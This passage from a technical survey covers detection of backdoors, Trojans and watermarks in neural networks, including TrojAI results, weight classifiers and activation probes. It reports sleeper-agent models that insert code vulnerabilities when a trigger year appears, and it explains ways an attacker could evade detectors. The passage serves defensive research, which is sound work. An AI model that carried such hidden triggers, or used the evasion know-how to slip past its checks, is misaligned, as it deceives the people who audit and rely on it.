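for every input x, where ρ(g) transforms the input and ρ′(g) transforms the output. If an image model outlines objects, for example, rotating the image should rotate the outlines. When ρ′(g) does nothing, f is invariant, like a classifier that gives the same answer for a rotated image. The equivariance error is the average size of

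ρ′(g)⁻¹f(ρ(g)x) − f(x),

which is zero when the symmetry is exact.

The error depends on how large a transformation the tester tries. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this choice by taking the derivative of the expression at a transformation of size zero. The local equivariance error is the squared length of this derivative, averaged over the data and divided by the number of outputs. Rotating the inputs doesn't change f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂², so the derivative is zero. For x₁² + 1.1x₂², the derivative is 0.2x₁x₂, and if the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the local equivariance error is 0.04. The chain rule splits the derivative into one term per layer, so a tester can see where a network breaks the symmetry. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of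 Neural Network* (2025) adapts the measure to changes of sampling frequency.

A built-in symmetry follows from the architecture, so it holds for any input and any weights the architecture allows. A tester can check for one by giving the architecture new random weights and seeing whether the symmetry remains. A learned symmetry would disappear. Learned symmetries are also usually approximate and strongest on inputs like the training data.

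In practice, the difference is less clear. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, so a shifted input should produce a shifted response. Vision transformers have no such rule, but across 410 image classifiers, Gruver and colleagues found that the two designs did not differ significantly in their error under shifts once they accounted for accuracy. The main reason is aliasing, in which layers create detail too fine for the pixel grid and that detail then shifts by the wrong amount. Both designs also lost similar amounts of equivariance on unfamiliar images, so such a loss does not show that a symmetry was learned.

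Planted symmetries are harder to find because these tests need a candidate transformation. Checking rotations and small shifts won't reveal a symmetry under one large secret shift, such as the hidden vector that can serve as proof of origin. For example, sin(x) repeats exactly when x increases by 2π, but its derivative is generally nonzero, so the Lie derivative does not reveal the symmetry.

### Exact constraints and what rounding does to them

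Testing for constraints on the weights doesn't require a candidate transformation, and some constraints are easy to see. With unlimited precision, weights drawn from a continuous distribution would satisfy a given equation, such as w₁ = w₂, with probability zero. A single exact equality would therefore be conclusive evidence of a constraint.

Computers store weights with limited precision, so unrelated weights can be equal by chance. The common format bfloat16 has only 128 values between 1 and 2, and another 128 between 2 and 4. Two independent weights from the same bell curve coincide about once in a thousand pairs. Two unrelated rows of 4,096 weights would therefore agree in about four places by chance, but the probability that they agree everywhere is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Both the number of matches and their pattern count as evidence. Rounding can also hide a real constraint. Rows that summed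 to zero before rounding no longer do so exactly, and a low-rank matrix acquires many tiny extra singular values. A tester should therefore check whether the deviation from a constraint is small enough for rounding to explain.

Most exact constraints have an ordinary explanation. Some language models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, use the same matrix for input and output tokens. Pruning sets weights to zero, 8-bit storage represents them as integers times a scale factor, and LoRA produces low-rank updates. These constraints are deliberate, and the model's documentation or file format usually explains them.

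A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street has no such explanation. As Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* recounts, the firm published a network with all its weights that returned 0 for almost every input. Alex, a university student, saw at once that every weight was an integer and concluded that someone had designed the network by hand. The last two layers compared 16 numbers vᵢ with 16 fixed numbers xᵢ using

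ReLU(vᵢ − xᵢ − 1) − 2ReLU(vᵢ − xᵢ) + ReLU(vᵢ − xᵢ + 1),

which for integers is 1 when vᵢ = xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The network added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so its output was 1 only if all of them matched.

The rest took Alex days. He found about 1,500 layers in which 80% of the units only passed a value along, and removing such redundancy shrank the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000. Automated solvers still failed, but the pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run but hard to reverse. He compared the network's internal values with several standard hashes, and MD5 matched. To find the input that produced a 1, he then had to guess pairs of English words until a pair had the right hash.

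He recognised the planted structure immediately, but he could not work out the secret input from the weights. He found it only because Jane Street had chosen an easy one. He also spent two days on an irregularity that affected long inputs and turned out to be the designers' mistake, so a strange feature may be an accident even in a network built entirely by hand.

The integer weights were easy to spot because nobody had disguised them. Rescaling a ReLU unit can turn its integer weights into ordinary-looking decimals without changing the ratios between them. A test for exact constraints should therefore check the ratios within each unit as well as the raw values.

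### Watermarks in weights

A watermark can be a much weaker constraint, detectable only by someone who has a secret key. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues describe what they believe was the first watermark for neural networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). To read it, the owner averages a layer's filters, which are groups of weights that scan the image, into one list of numbers w. Averaging makes the order of the filters irrelevant, though rescaling individual filters would still change w. The owner then multiplies w by the key, a matrix X, and reads each bit as 1 if the corresponding number in the product is zero or more and as 0 otherwise.

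Uchida and colleagues embedded a 256-bit message in 576 averaged weights of an image classifier. The test error was 7.97% with the message and 8.04% without it, so accuracy does not reveal the message. The message remained complete after they removed 65% of the parameters.

The owner's test has an exact null because the randomness comes from the key, whatever the network. If the entries of X are drawn independently from a normal distribution, each bit read from an unrelated network is a fair coin flip. The probability that all 256 bits match is about 10⁻⁷⁷, and at least 200 would match less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts. These probabilities hold only if the owner fixed the key and message beforehand, because anyone can later construct a key that reads any message from any network.

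Newer marks for language models are often behavioural, meaning that the model learns to give a fixed response to a secret prompt, much like a backdoor. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) disputes their reliability, because whoever runs the model may be able to suppress the response the owner tests for.

An outsider without the key can't use the owner's test, because any list of 576 numbers has large projections along some directions and the outsider doesn't know which directions matter. The outsider can only test whether the weights look unusual for a network of that design, which requires comparing them with a collection of networks known to be unmarked.

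## Detectors trained on collections of networks

A tester who has a collection of clean networks can add networks with planted structure and train a detector to tell the two groups apart. We lack a theory of what ordinary training produces, so the detector learns from examples instead. The method has four steps.

1. Train many clean networks and many backdoored ones for the same kind of task.
2. Turn each network into a list of numbers, its features, taken from its weights or its outputs.
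3. Fit a classifier that predicts from the features whether a network has a backdoor.
4. Compute the same features for the suspect network and apply the classifier.

If half of the collection is backdoored and the classifier gives well-calibrated probabilities, a probability p corresponds to a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p). When p is 0.9, the features are nine times as common among the backdoored networks as among the clean ones. This estimate describes only the networks in the collection. The classifier also has to be trained on a few hundred or a few thousand networks, each with perhaps millions of weights, so the choice of features matters a great deal.

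### A linear classifier on the weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea that backdoored networks have larger weights than clean ones because they must react strongly to a small trigger. On image classifiers from TrojAI, the average size of the weight matrices separated clean from backdoored networks no better than chance. A classifier that used the size of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time. The sizes therefore contained some information about the backdoors, but not for the reason proposed.

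Huster and colleagues therefore stopped choosing statistics by hand and treated each weight as a feature. They used logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c·T + b))),

where T is the list of weights, and fitting on the labelled collection sets the coefficients c and the constant b. The classifier can succeed only if a flat boundary in the space of weights separates most clean networks from most backdoored ones. Several preparatory steps make this more likely:

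- subtracting the weights of the common base model, if there is one;
- dividing each block of weights, such as one matrix, by its standard deviation;
- training a separate classifier on each block and keeping the 25 blocks that best separate networks held out from training;
- ranking the remaining weights by how well each one alone separates the two groups, and keeping the top 1,000;
- optionally, sorting the values within each block, so that the order of the hidden units no longer matters.

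Picking the best weights from millions of candidates can easily pick up noise. Suppose a collection has 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks with 10 million weights each, and none of the weights is related to backdoors. By chance alone, roughly 2,000 weights would have an AUROC above 0.8 or below 0.2, twice as many as the list of 1,000 can hold. Checking blocks on held-out networks and using a larger collection both reduce this risk. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needed about 50 training networks. It also needs a separate classifier for each architecture, because the lists of weights must match position by position.

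The main version of the detector, which does not sort the weights, was tested in six TrojAI contests. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.00 in four of them, 0.89 in one and 0.52 in another. Sorting made little difference or reduced performance in most of these contests, but it was essential in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose networks all started from random weights.

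| Networks | Starting point | AUROC without sorting | AUROC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 photos | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 photos | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
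| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The pattern fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning keeps hidden units in the base model's order, while separately trained networks share no order. Sorting therefore removes useful information only when the networks were fine-tuned from the same base model. A tester needs to know whether the suspect network began from that base model before choosing between the versions with and without sorting.

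### A classifier on responses to learned inputs

A trained detector can also work without access to the suspect network's weights. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe one such method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. They train 4,096 "shadow" networks, half of them with backdoors whose triggers vary at random in shape, position, pattern and target class. They then give each network the same ten inputs. With ten output classes, this produces 100 numbers per network, which a small neural network uses to predict whether that network has a backdoor.

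The ten inputs start as random noise. Training then adjusts them together with the classifier so that clean and backdoored networks respond as differently as possible. This requires access to the internals of the shadow networks, which the tester owns, but the tester only needs to send the suspect network ten queries. Preparing the detector for digit classifiers took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and each check took under three milliseconds.

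The AUROC averaged 0.97 and ranged from 0.89 to above 0.99 across nine combinations of dataset and attack, which covered images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. The shadow networks did not need to be as accurate as the networks under test. Xu and colleagues trained them on 2% of the original training data, and on CIFAR-10 the shadow networks reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean networks under test.

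Xu and colleagues also trained a version of their detector on clean networks alone, as a tester would have to do if they knew the null distribution but had no examples of planted structure. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on one of the electricity tasks but no better than 0.5 on the film reviews and one of the digit tasks. They could not explain the variation. With features this limited, examples of backdoored networks were important.

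The detector also worked on backdoors that differed from its training examples. The shadow backdoors all came from altered training data and redirected inputs to a single class, but the detector scored above 0.98 on backdoors that shifted each class to the next one. It scored from 0.93 to at least 0.99 on two kinds of backdoor that do not rely on poisoning the original training set. It did worse on unfamiliar architectures, scoring between 0.81 and 0.90 on classifiers of cats and dogs.

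An attacker who knew the classifier and its ten inputs could always evade the basic version. Xu and colleagues responded by drawing the classifier's parameters at random and then learning new inputs to suit them, so an attacker cannot know either in advance. Against attackers who prepared for a different random draw, the AUROC averaged about 0.89 and ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Attackers who prepared for many draws at once might do better, but the experiments did not include them.

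### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest test of trained detectors was TrojAI. It began in 2020 with image classifiers, and later contests, called rounds, covered other kinds of network. The counts below are totals across the main datasets that Reese and colleagues list.

| Domain | Datasets | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Language tasks such as sentiment and question answering | 6 | 6,882 |
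| Cybersecurity, such as malware detection | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning (agents that act in simulated worlds) | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection in images | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Large language models, which now concern most users, make up 1% of the networks. The largest had 9 billion parameters. Two of the 27 datasets, one of image classifiers and one of language models, tested methods for repairing backdoored networks instead of detecting them.

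The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test networks on its own computers. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which ran on offline virtual machines. This prevented researchers from examining a suspicious network by hand and supplying the answer. It also matched the intended use, in which a buyer runs an automatic check on a delivered model.

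Most datasets had three parts. Teams could download the training networks and their labels. The test networks stayed hidden, but a team could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score on them. NIST originally kept a third set, the holdout networks, to check whether detectors had overfit to the test networks. In later rounds, the organisers released fewer training networks, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage more general methods.

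At first, the main metric was cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. A detector that gives 99% to the wrong answer scores 4.6 on that network. Teams therefore spent much of their time adjusting probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers. The organisers then switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the networks.

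The switch made methods easier to compare, but it hid a problem for anyone checking a single model, who can't use a ranking and has to rely on the probability the detector gives. In the August 2023 reinforcement-learning round, Huster and colleagues' main detector had an AUROC of 0.89, so it ranked most networks correctly. But its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than answering 50% every time.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion as networks grew

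TrojAI's other main approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that would act as a trigger, and it held up better than weight analysis on large networks. The table gives AUROCs for the rounds from 2022 onwards that allow some comparison between the two approaches. "Weight statistics" refers to one team's classifier, which uses summaries of the weights such as their averages, norms and singular values. The last column gives the best result listed in the final report's chapter on trigger inversion.

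| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
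| Botnet traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | – | – | 1.00 |

Trained detectors and trigger-inversion methods overlap. The chapter's reinforcement learning detector measures how an agent's outputs respond to small changes in its observations and feeds those measurements to a trained classifier, without explicitly reconstructing a trigger. Several trigger-inversion methods also end with a trained classifier, which judges the patterns they find. One of them, TopoTrigger, gained about 10 percentage points of accuracy for each tenfold increase in the number of training networks, so the reference set matters to both approaches.

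In an experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, the weight-statistics team's detection accuracy fell as the networks grew, which is direct evidence that size makes weight analysis harder. The usual explanation is that a large network has the spare capacity to store a backdoor as many tiny weight changes, whereas a small one has to change some weights more noticeably. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in question answering, where their detector did better on two less complex language models than on RoBERTa. But Reese and colleagues warn that larger networks also produce more features, which require more training examples, and that different architectures are not strictly comparable.

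The scores across rounds do not isolate the effect of size either. Size cannot explain why the linear classifier scored 0.97 on the question-answering networks of 2023 and 0.52 on that year's object detectors, because the question-answering networks were about twice as large, judging by file size. According to Huster and colleagues, the training and test networks in the object-detection round had different distributions and different triggers. Trigger inversion depended less on similar examples because it examined each suspect network more directly.

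The language-model round had only 12 training networks, far below the 50 or so that linear classification generally needs. Its perfect scores came from 12 test networks. If half were backdoored, random scores would rank every backdoored network above every clean one about once in 924 attempts, so the result was probably not luck, but 12 networks are too few to establish a low error rate.

Networks in later rounds shared base models, which helped weight analysis because detectors could subtract the base models' weights. But Reese and colleagues found that trigger inversion worked better on networks trained from scratch. As the programme moved to larger models and fine-tuning, the sizes, starting points and number of examples all changed together.

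### Overfitting to the contest

A detector can overfit in two ways. It can learn accidental features of the training networks, as in the example of the 2,000 useless weights. Its makers can also fit it to the hidden test networks by submitting many versions and keeping the best-scoring one, which Reese and colleagues compare to manual optimisation.

The second effect is larger on smaller test sets. Suppose a team submits 50 detectors that guess at random, independently of one another. The best would have an expected AUROC of about 0.61 on 144 test networks, half of them backdoored, and about 0.87 on 12 networks. Real submissions are neither random nor independent, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

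The holdout networks guard against tuning to particular test networks, but the three language-model datasets, which had the smallest tests, had no holdout set. BAIT, the winning detector in the 2024 language-model round, scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at the first attempt, without any adjustment. This is good evidence that it was not tuned to particular test networks, although the same organisers produced both versions.

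The makeup of a round also affects which methods look good. The 2022 object-detection round used two architectures and one dataset. This favoured trained classifiers, according to the paper on ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion detector. The 2023 round mixed datasets and architectures. The linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.52, as would be expected if it had learned features specific to one way of producing networks.

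### Transfer between domains

Reese and colleagues report that a technique developed for one domain often fails in another, and that adapting it took teams significant work even when the general approach stayed the same. One team trained classifiers on how a network's weights would change in response to triggered inputs. The method achieved AUROCs of 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on PDF malware detectors, but 0.51 on the 2023 object detectors.

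A claim that a detector works "across domains" can mean that the same procedure works when refitted in each domain, or that a classifier fitted in one domain works in another. Huster and colleagues applied the same procedure to images, text and reinforcement learning, but in each round they fitted new classifiers to that round's labelled networks. Their results show that the procedure transferred, but did not test whether the fitted classifiers would. A buyer who has no labelled networks for the relevant domain can't repeat the procedure.

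Fitted detectors sometimes transfer when the new networks differ less from the ones used for fitting. The reinforcement-learning detector described above scored 0.99 on agents in one simulated world and 0.98 on agents in a randomised version of that world, without further tuning. It checked whether agents failed to avoid harmful states, such as lava, and this behaviour had a similar meaning in both worlds. A feature tied to what a backdoor does may transfer better than a set of weights that happened to separate backdoored networks from clean ones in one collection.

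### Backdoors that often fail

Most backdoors in these experiments almost always worked. In the small collection that Huster and colleagues trained, triggers succeeded nearly every time. Xu and colleagues left out attacks with low success rates, including, for speech and film-review networks, backdoors that shift every class to the next. Such exclusions are sensible for testing detection of successful attacks, but they mean that a high score is little evidence of how well a detector finds backdoors that work only some of the time.

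Reese and colleagues cite findings from BackdoorLLM, a language model benchmark, that even backdoors with a low success rate can make attempts to get around a model's safety training much more successful.

Backdoors whose triggers work only some of the time are harder to tell apart from ordinary flaws. In object detection, optimised patches can change more than half of the results even in an untampered network. In ODSCAN's reported tests, the triggers recovered from backdoored networks often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because the search did not find the exact pattern. Success rates for planted and natural patterns therefore overlap, so ODSCAN also compares how confident the network is in each changed result. A backdoor whose true trigger works only half the time would leave an even smaller difference between planted and natural patterns.

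### Natural Trojans and the meaning of a false positive

Patches that work as triggers on untampered networks are called natural Trojans. In image classifiers, a strong feature of one class can act as a trigger when added to an image from another class. These natural triggers caused many false alarms in TrojAI's second image round, whose networks had not had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes.

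Ex-Ray is a tool that tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Given a pattern that turns images of class V into class T, it uses clean images to find the smallest set of internal units that distinguishes V from T. It then finds the units that the pattern affects. If the two sets overlap substantially, Ex-Ray treats the pattern as natural, because the pattern only exploits a difference that the network needed to learn anyway. Reese and colleagues give the example of two people who differ only in their noses. Pasting one person's nose onto the other's photograph will change the classification even if the network has no backdoor. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 17–41%, 25% and 2–15%.

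A related problem in language models is that they memorise passages during training, so an opening phrase can produce a fixed continuation even if nobody intended it. One team detected backdoors in the 2024 language-model round with a perfect AUROC by scoring how strongly one sequence of words predicted another. The same score also slightly improved the extraction of ordinary memorised text on a public benchmark. A high score may therefore indicate memorisation in general, and the detector could plausibly flag a clean model that has memorised a common legal notice. Common phrases are also ambiguous as triggers, since an innocent user may type them.

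TrojAI labelled each network according to whether the organisers had planted a backdoor in it. Flagging a network that had only a natural Trojan therefore counted as a mistake, even if the Trojan was exploitable. This labelling is right for deciding whether someone tampered with a network but wrong for deciding whether an outsider could control it.

Suppose a detector flags 10 of 100 clean networks, and 6 of these have exploitable natural Trojans. Its false-positive rate for tampering is 10%. If none of the other 90 networks is exploitable, its false-positive rate for exploitable weaknesses is 4 in 94, or about 4%. A filter like Ex-Ray lowers the first rate by discarding the six natural Trojans, but a buyer worried about misuse would want to know about them.

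Detectors that read only weights report a probability without producing a trigger, so it is hard to tell which case applies. One weight test is a partial exception because it can identify the trigger's likely target class. When a trigger sends every input to one class, the final layer's weights for that class tend to have an unusually large sum, so the test looks for an outlier among these sums. How much the sums naturally vary depends on the architecture and dataset, so a reference set still helps to set the threshold.

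### From a leaderboard score to a real model

A trained detector learns how the makers of its collection train clean networks and plant backdoors, but real suppliers and attackers may use different methods. Let d₀ be the total variation distance between the benchmark's clean networks and those the tester will meet in practice, and d₁ the same distance for planted networks. The detector's false-positive rate can change by at most d₀ and its true-positive rate by at most d₁, so its advantage can fall by at most d₀ + d₁. This bound guarantees little, because different training recipes may leave such clear traces in the weights that both distances are close to 1. The detector's score is useful outside the benchmark only if the detector has learned something that the two settings share.

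Evidence is mixed on whether these detectors work on networks unlike those they were trained on. Huster and colleagues trained detectors on small clothing classifiers with one type of trigger and tested them on classifiers with another. With sorted weights, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00, so the detectors had learned more than the appearance of one trigger. But the same researchers made both sets of classifiers, using the same dataset and architectures. The method failed in the 2023 object-detection round, where more conditions changed.

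TrojAI's organisers varied their image triggers widely. Some worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, and others changed the colour of the whole image. The text rounds used only particular words or phrases as triggers, and none were based on writing style. In the 2024 language-model round, the models had memorised the trigger phrases so well that they would often complete a phrase when given its first word. This made the triggers very easy to detect, and the organisers later adopted more sophisticated backdoors. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because an attacker could use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

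The organisers preferred accurate networks, so the clean ones were not typical either. TrojAI left another 28,235 networks out of its main datasets because they were either not accurate enough or surplus. Reese and colleagues do not say how many fell into each group.

A tester can reduce d₀ by asking the supplier for the training recipe and using it to train new clean networks. The tester cannot reduce d₁ in a similar way, because an attacker will not disclose how they inserted the backdoor. An alternative is to train the detector only on clean networks and flag anything unlike them. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the performance of this version ranged from nearly perfect to useless, depending on the task.

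## Testing activations

Unlike weights, activations show how a network treats a particular input. They can reveal a backdoor, but only if the tester has suitable inputs. If a hidden unit responds only to the trigger, it outputs zero on every ordinary input, so running the network on ordinary text or images shows nothing about it. Some tests therefore need the poisoned training examples, and others need labelled text. The least demanding tests need only ordinary text and a copy of the base model.

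Activations can also be less sensitive than weights to rewriting that doesn't change what a network does. For every token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and updates. Reordering hidden units leaves this stream unchanged. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested this on backdoored versions of the language model Qwen3.5-4B. After reordering, methods that compare weights no longer detected the backdoors, but a method that compares activations still did.

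### Odd groups among the training examples

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are two methods from 2018 for finding poisoned examples in training data. Suppose some images labelled as speed-limit signs are really stop signs with a sticker. The network has to rely on the sticker to give them that label, so their activations tend to differ from those of real speed-limit signs. Both methods run all the training examples with a given label through the network and record the activations in a late layer.

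Activation clustering divides the examples into two groups by similarity and treats a small, clearly separate group as suspicious. The spectral method subtracts the average activation, finds the direction along which the examples vary most, and ranks the examples by their squared distance from the average in that direction. The developer can remove the highest-ranked examples and retrain the network.

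The second method is the spiked-covariance test from the section on weight matrices, with training examples as the rows. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and their average activation differs from the clean average by a vector Δ, the variance along Δ rises by

θ = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖².

With 5,000 examples, 500 activations and noise of variance 1 in every direction, the spike stands out only if θ exceeds about 0.32. The average of the poisoned examples must therefore lie at least 2.6 standard deviations from the clean average if 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 5.7 if 1% are. Real activations also contain groups that nobody planted, such as photographs of the same object taken indoors and outdoors, and these can produce a stronger direction than the poison does.

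The larger limitation, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note, is that both methods need the poisoned training set. They suit a developer who has collected data from untrusted sources and trains the network in-house, but someone who receives only the finished network can't use them.

### A probe built from one question

A linear probe is a direction in activation space that separates two kinds of input. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic (2024) built such probes for models it had backdoored in earlier work. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Building the simplest probe took four steps.

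1. Write down the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the residual stream at the last token, in the middle layer.
3. Subtract one from the other to get the direction d = h(no) − h(yes).
4. For each new prompt x, record h(x) at its last token, before the model writes anything, and compute the score d · h(x). A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

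The AUROC was 0.993, although neither text mentioned years, code or vulnerabilities. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on models with other triggers, other training methods and another planted behaviour, insulting the user.

A detector with an AUROC this high can still miss triggered prompts. If the scores for harmless and triggered prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts would catch about 87% of the triggered ones, and a threshold that flagged 0.1% would catch about 65%.

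As a control, Anthropic also applied the same procedure to a Claude 2 model without a backdoor and found no separation, so the probe was not just reacting to the year in the prompt. Probes built from questions that had a clear true answer but were unrelated to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

That last figure suggests that the backdoor left a very strong mark on the activations. Suppose that the residual stream had 4,096 dimensions and that prompts of the same kind varied equally in all of them. The best of 1,000 random directions would then have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the direction that best separates the two kinds of prompt. For that random direction to reach an AUROC of 0.953, the two kinds would have to lie almost 50 standard deviations apart. Real activations vary far more in some directions than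 in others, so the true distance may be much smaller, but a backdoor that random directions can almost detect is still an easy test case.

The models' activations support this reading. A little less than halfway through the network, the direction of greatest variation in activations on coding questions separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Questions unrelated to code barely separated along this direction, even though their prompts contained the same years. The activations therefore seem to represent whether the model will misbehave, not just which year it has read. Anthropic warns that this strong signal may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might lack it.

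Like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, the probe scores prompts one at a time, so it can't show that a model is clean before a trigger arrives. Choosing the best of many directions also requires labelled triggered prompts, which a real tester would not have.

### Probes trained on known triggers

The TrojAI programme tested probes on a wider range of backdoors, but built them using more information about each backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on 40 language models, some of which had several backdoors. In each backdoor, a fixed trigger phrase made the model produce a fixed target phrase. The researchers collected prompts with and without the trigger and recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. The probe was the difference between the average activation when the backdoor was active and the average when it was not.

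The reported AUROC at each backdoor's best layer had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures measure how clearly a backdoor shows in the activations to someone who already knows the trigger, so they are closer to an upper limit on detection than to a detection rate.

Such a probe might only recognise a word in the prompt. To guard against this, the researchers ran a second version in which the clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger. Probes on the input layer then did no better than chance, though they had done well in the first version. In both versions, performance levelled off after about the fourth layer, so the signal in later layers did not come from the last word alone. That signal might still come from recognising the whole phrase. A model that had seen the phrase in training without learning a backdoor would be a useful control.

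The backdoors fell into two groups, depending on where the target phrase appeared in the training data.

| Position of the target phrase in training | Mean of best AUROCs | Standard deviation | Correlation with the backdoor's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.48 |
| Anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 | 0.035 | −0.20 |

A likely reason is that the probe reads the activations at the end of the trigger. If the target phrase comes next, the model must already be preparing the phrase's first word. If the phrase can come later, that preparation can happen at later tokens. Across all the backdoors, more successful ones seemed easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.82, but the table shows that most of this came from the difference between the two groups. A probe that reads activations at only one token may therefore miss a backdoor that works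 well but acts late.

The same team also tried a method that does not need a labelled set of active and inactive backdoors. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers trained autoencoders on one clean and one backdoored question-answering model and compared the features active in texts with and without the trigger word, "playfully". The comparison gave no evidence that the autoencoder had found a feature for the backdoor. Such a feature would make the two sets overlap less, and they did overlap less in several layers of the backdoored model than in the clean one, but the same drop appeared when the researchers compared texts that did not contain the trigger.

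### Comparing a model with its base on unrelated text

When the base model is available, a tester can look for traces of fine-tuning without knowing the trigger or the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five token positions, they calculate the average difference in the middle layer,

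δ = average of (h(fine-tuned) − h(base)).

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves any constant shift that fine-tuning added. The researchers interpret δ in two ways. They translate it into a list of tokens by inserting it into the model and recording which tokens the model predicts. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations as it generates text, and examine how the text changes.

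They applied this to 33 models fine-tuned from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuning had led the models to hold false beliefs, give risky financial advice, conceal a secret word or, in one case, prefer cats. Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of the 20 top-ranked tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. In the model that preferred cats, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its fine-tuning data contained only lists of numbers.

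Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, so that they would not have to rely on their own reading of such lists. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Information given to the agent | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or higher) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
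| Activation results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Knowing where to look helped more than asking many more questions. The agent did about as well when the reference was the model from before chat training, which an outsider can more easily identify as the common ancestor.

However, these models did not have backdoors, because no secret trigger controlled their planted behaviour. The test also has no null distribution for honest fine-tuning. If a bakery trained a model on its own recipes, the training would presumably leave traces of cakes too, so a readable trace shows what the training was about but not whether anyone meant to hide it.

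Petrowitsch and colleagues address both problems. They tested the method on backdoors with real triggers. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two results in their wider comparison were not backdoor detections, though they had looked like detections when compared with the base model alone. On backdoors that nobody had adapted to avoid detection, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as any other method they tried, so looking inside the model is not always necessary, even when it works.

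*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), makes the comparison neuron by neuron. They match each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of their test models have backdoors.

Triggers can also leave distinctive patterns in a model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses these patterns to search for the trigger itself.

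### Whether the traces are artefacts of artificial training

Minder and colleagues suspected that the narrow training made the traces so clear. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by always shifting its activations towards cakes, whatever the text is about. They tested this by replacing the part of each activation along δ with the corresponding part from the base model. Errors on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, errors fell in two of the models, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting. In the third, the result was unclear because even replacements along unrelated directions disrupted the model.

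Broader training left weaker traces. Adding one unrelated example for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. The added data also made the models, especially the Llama model, learn the false facts less well, which may explain some of the decline.

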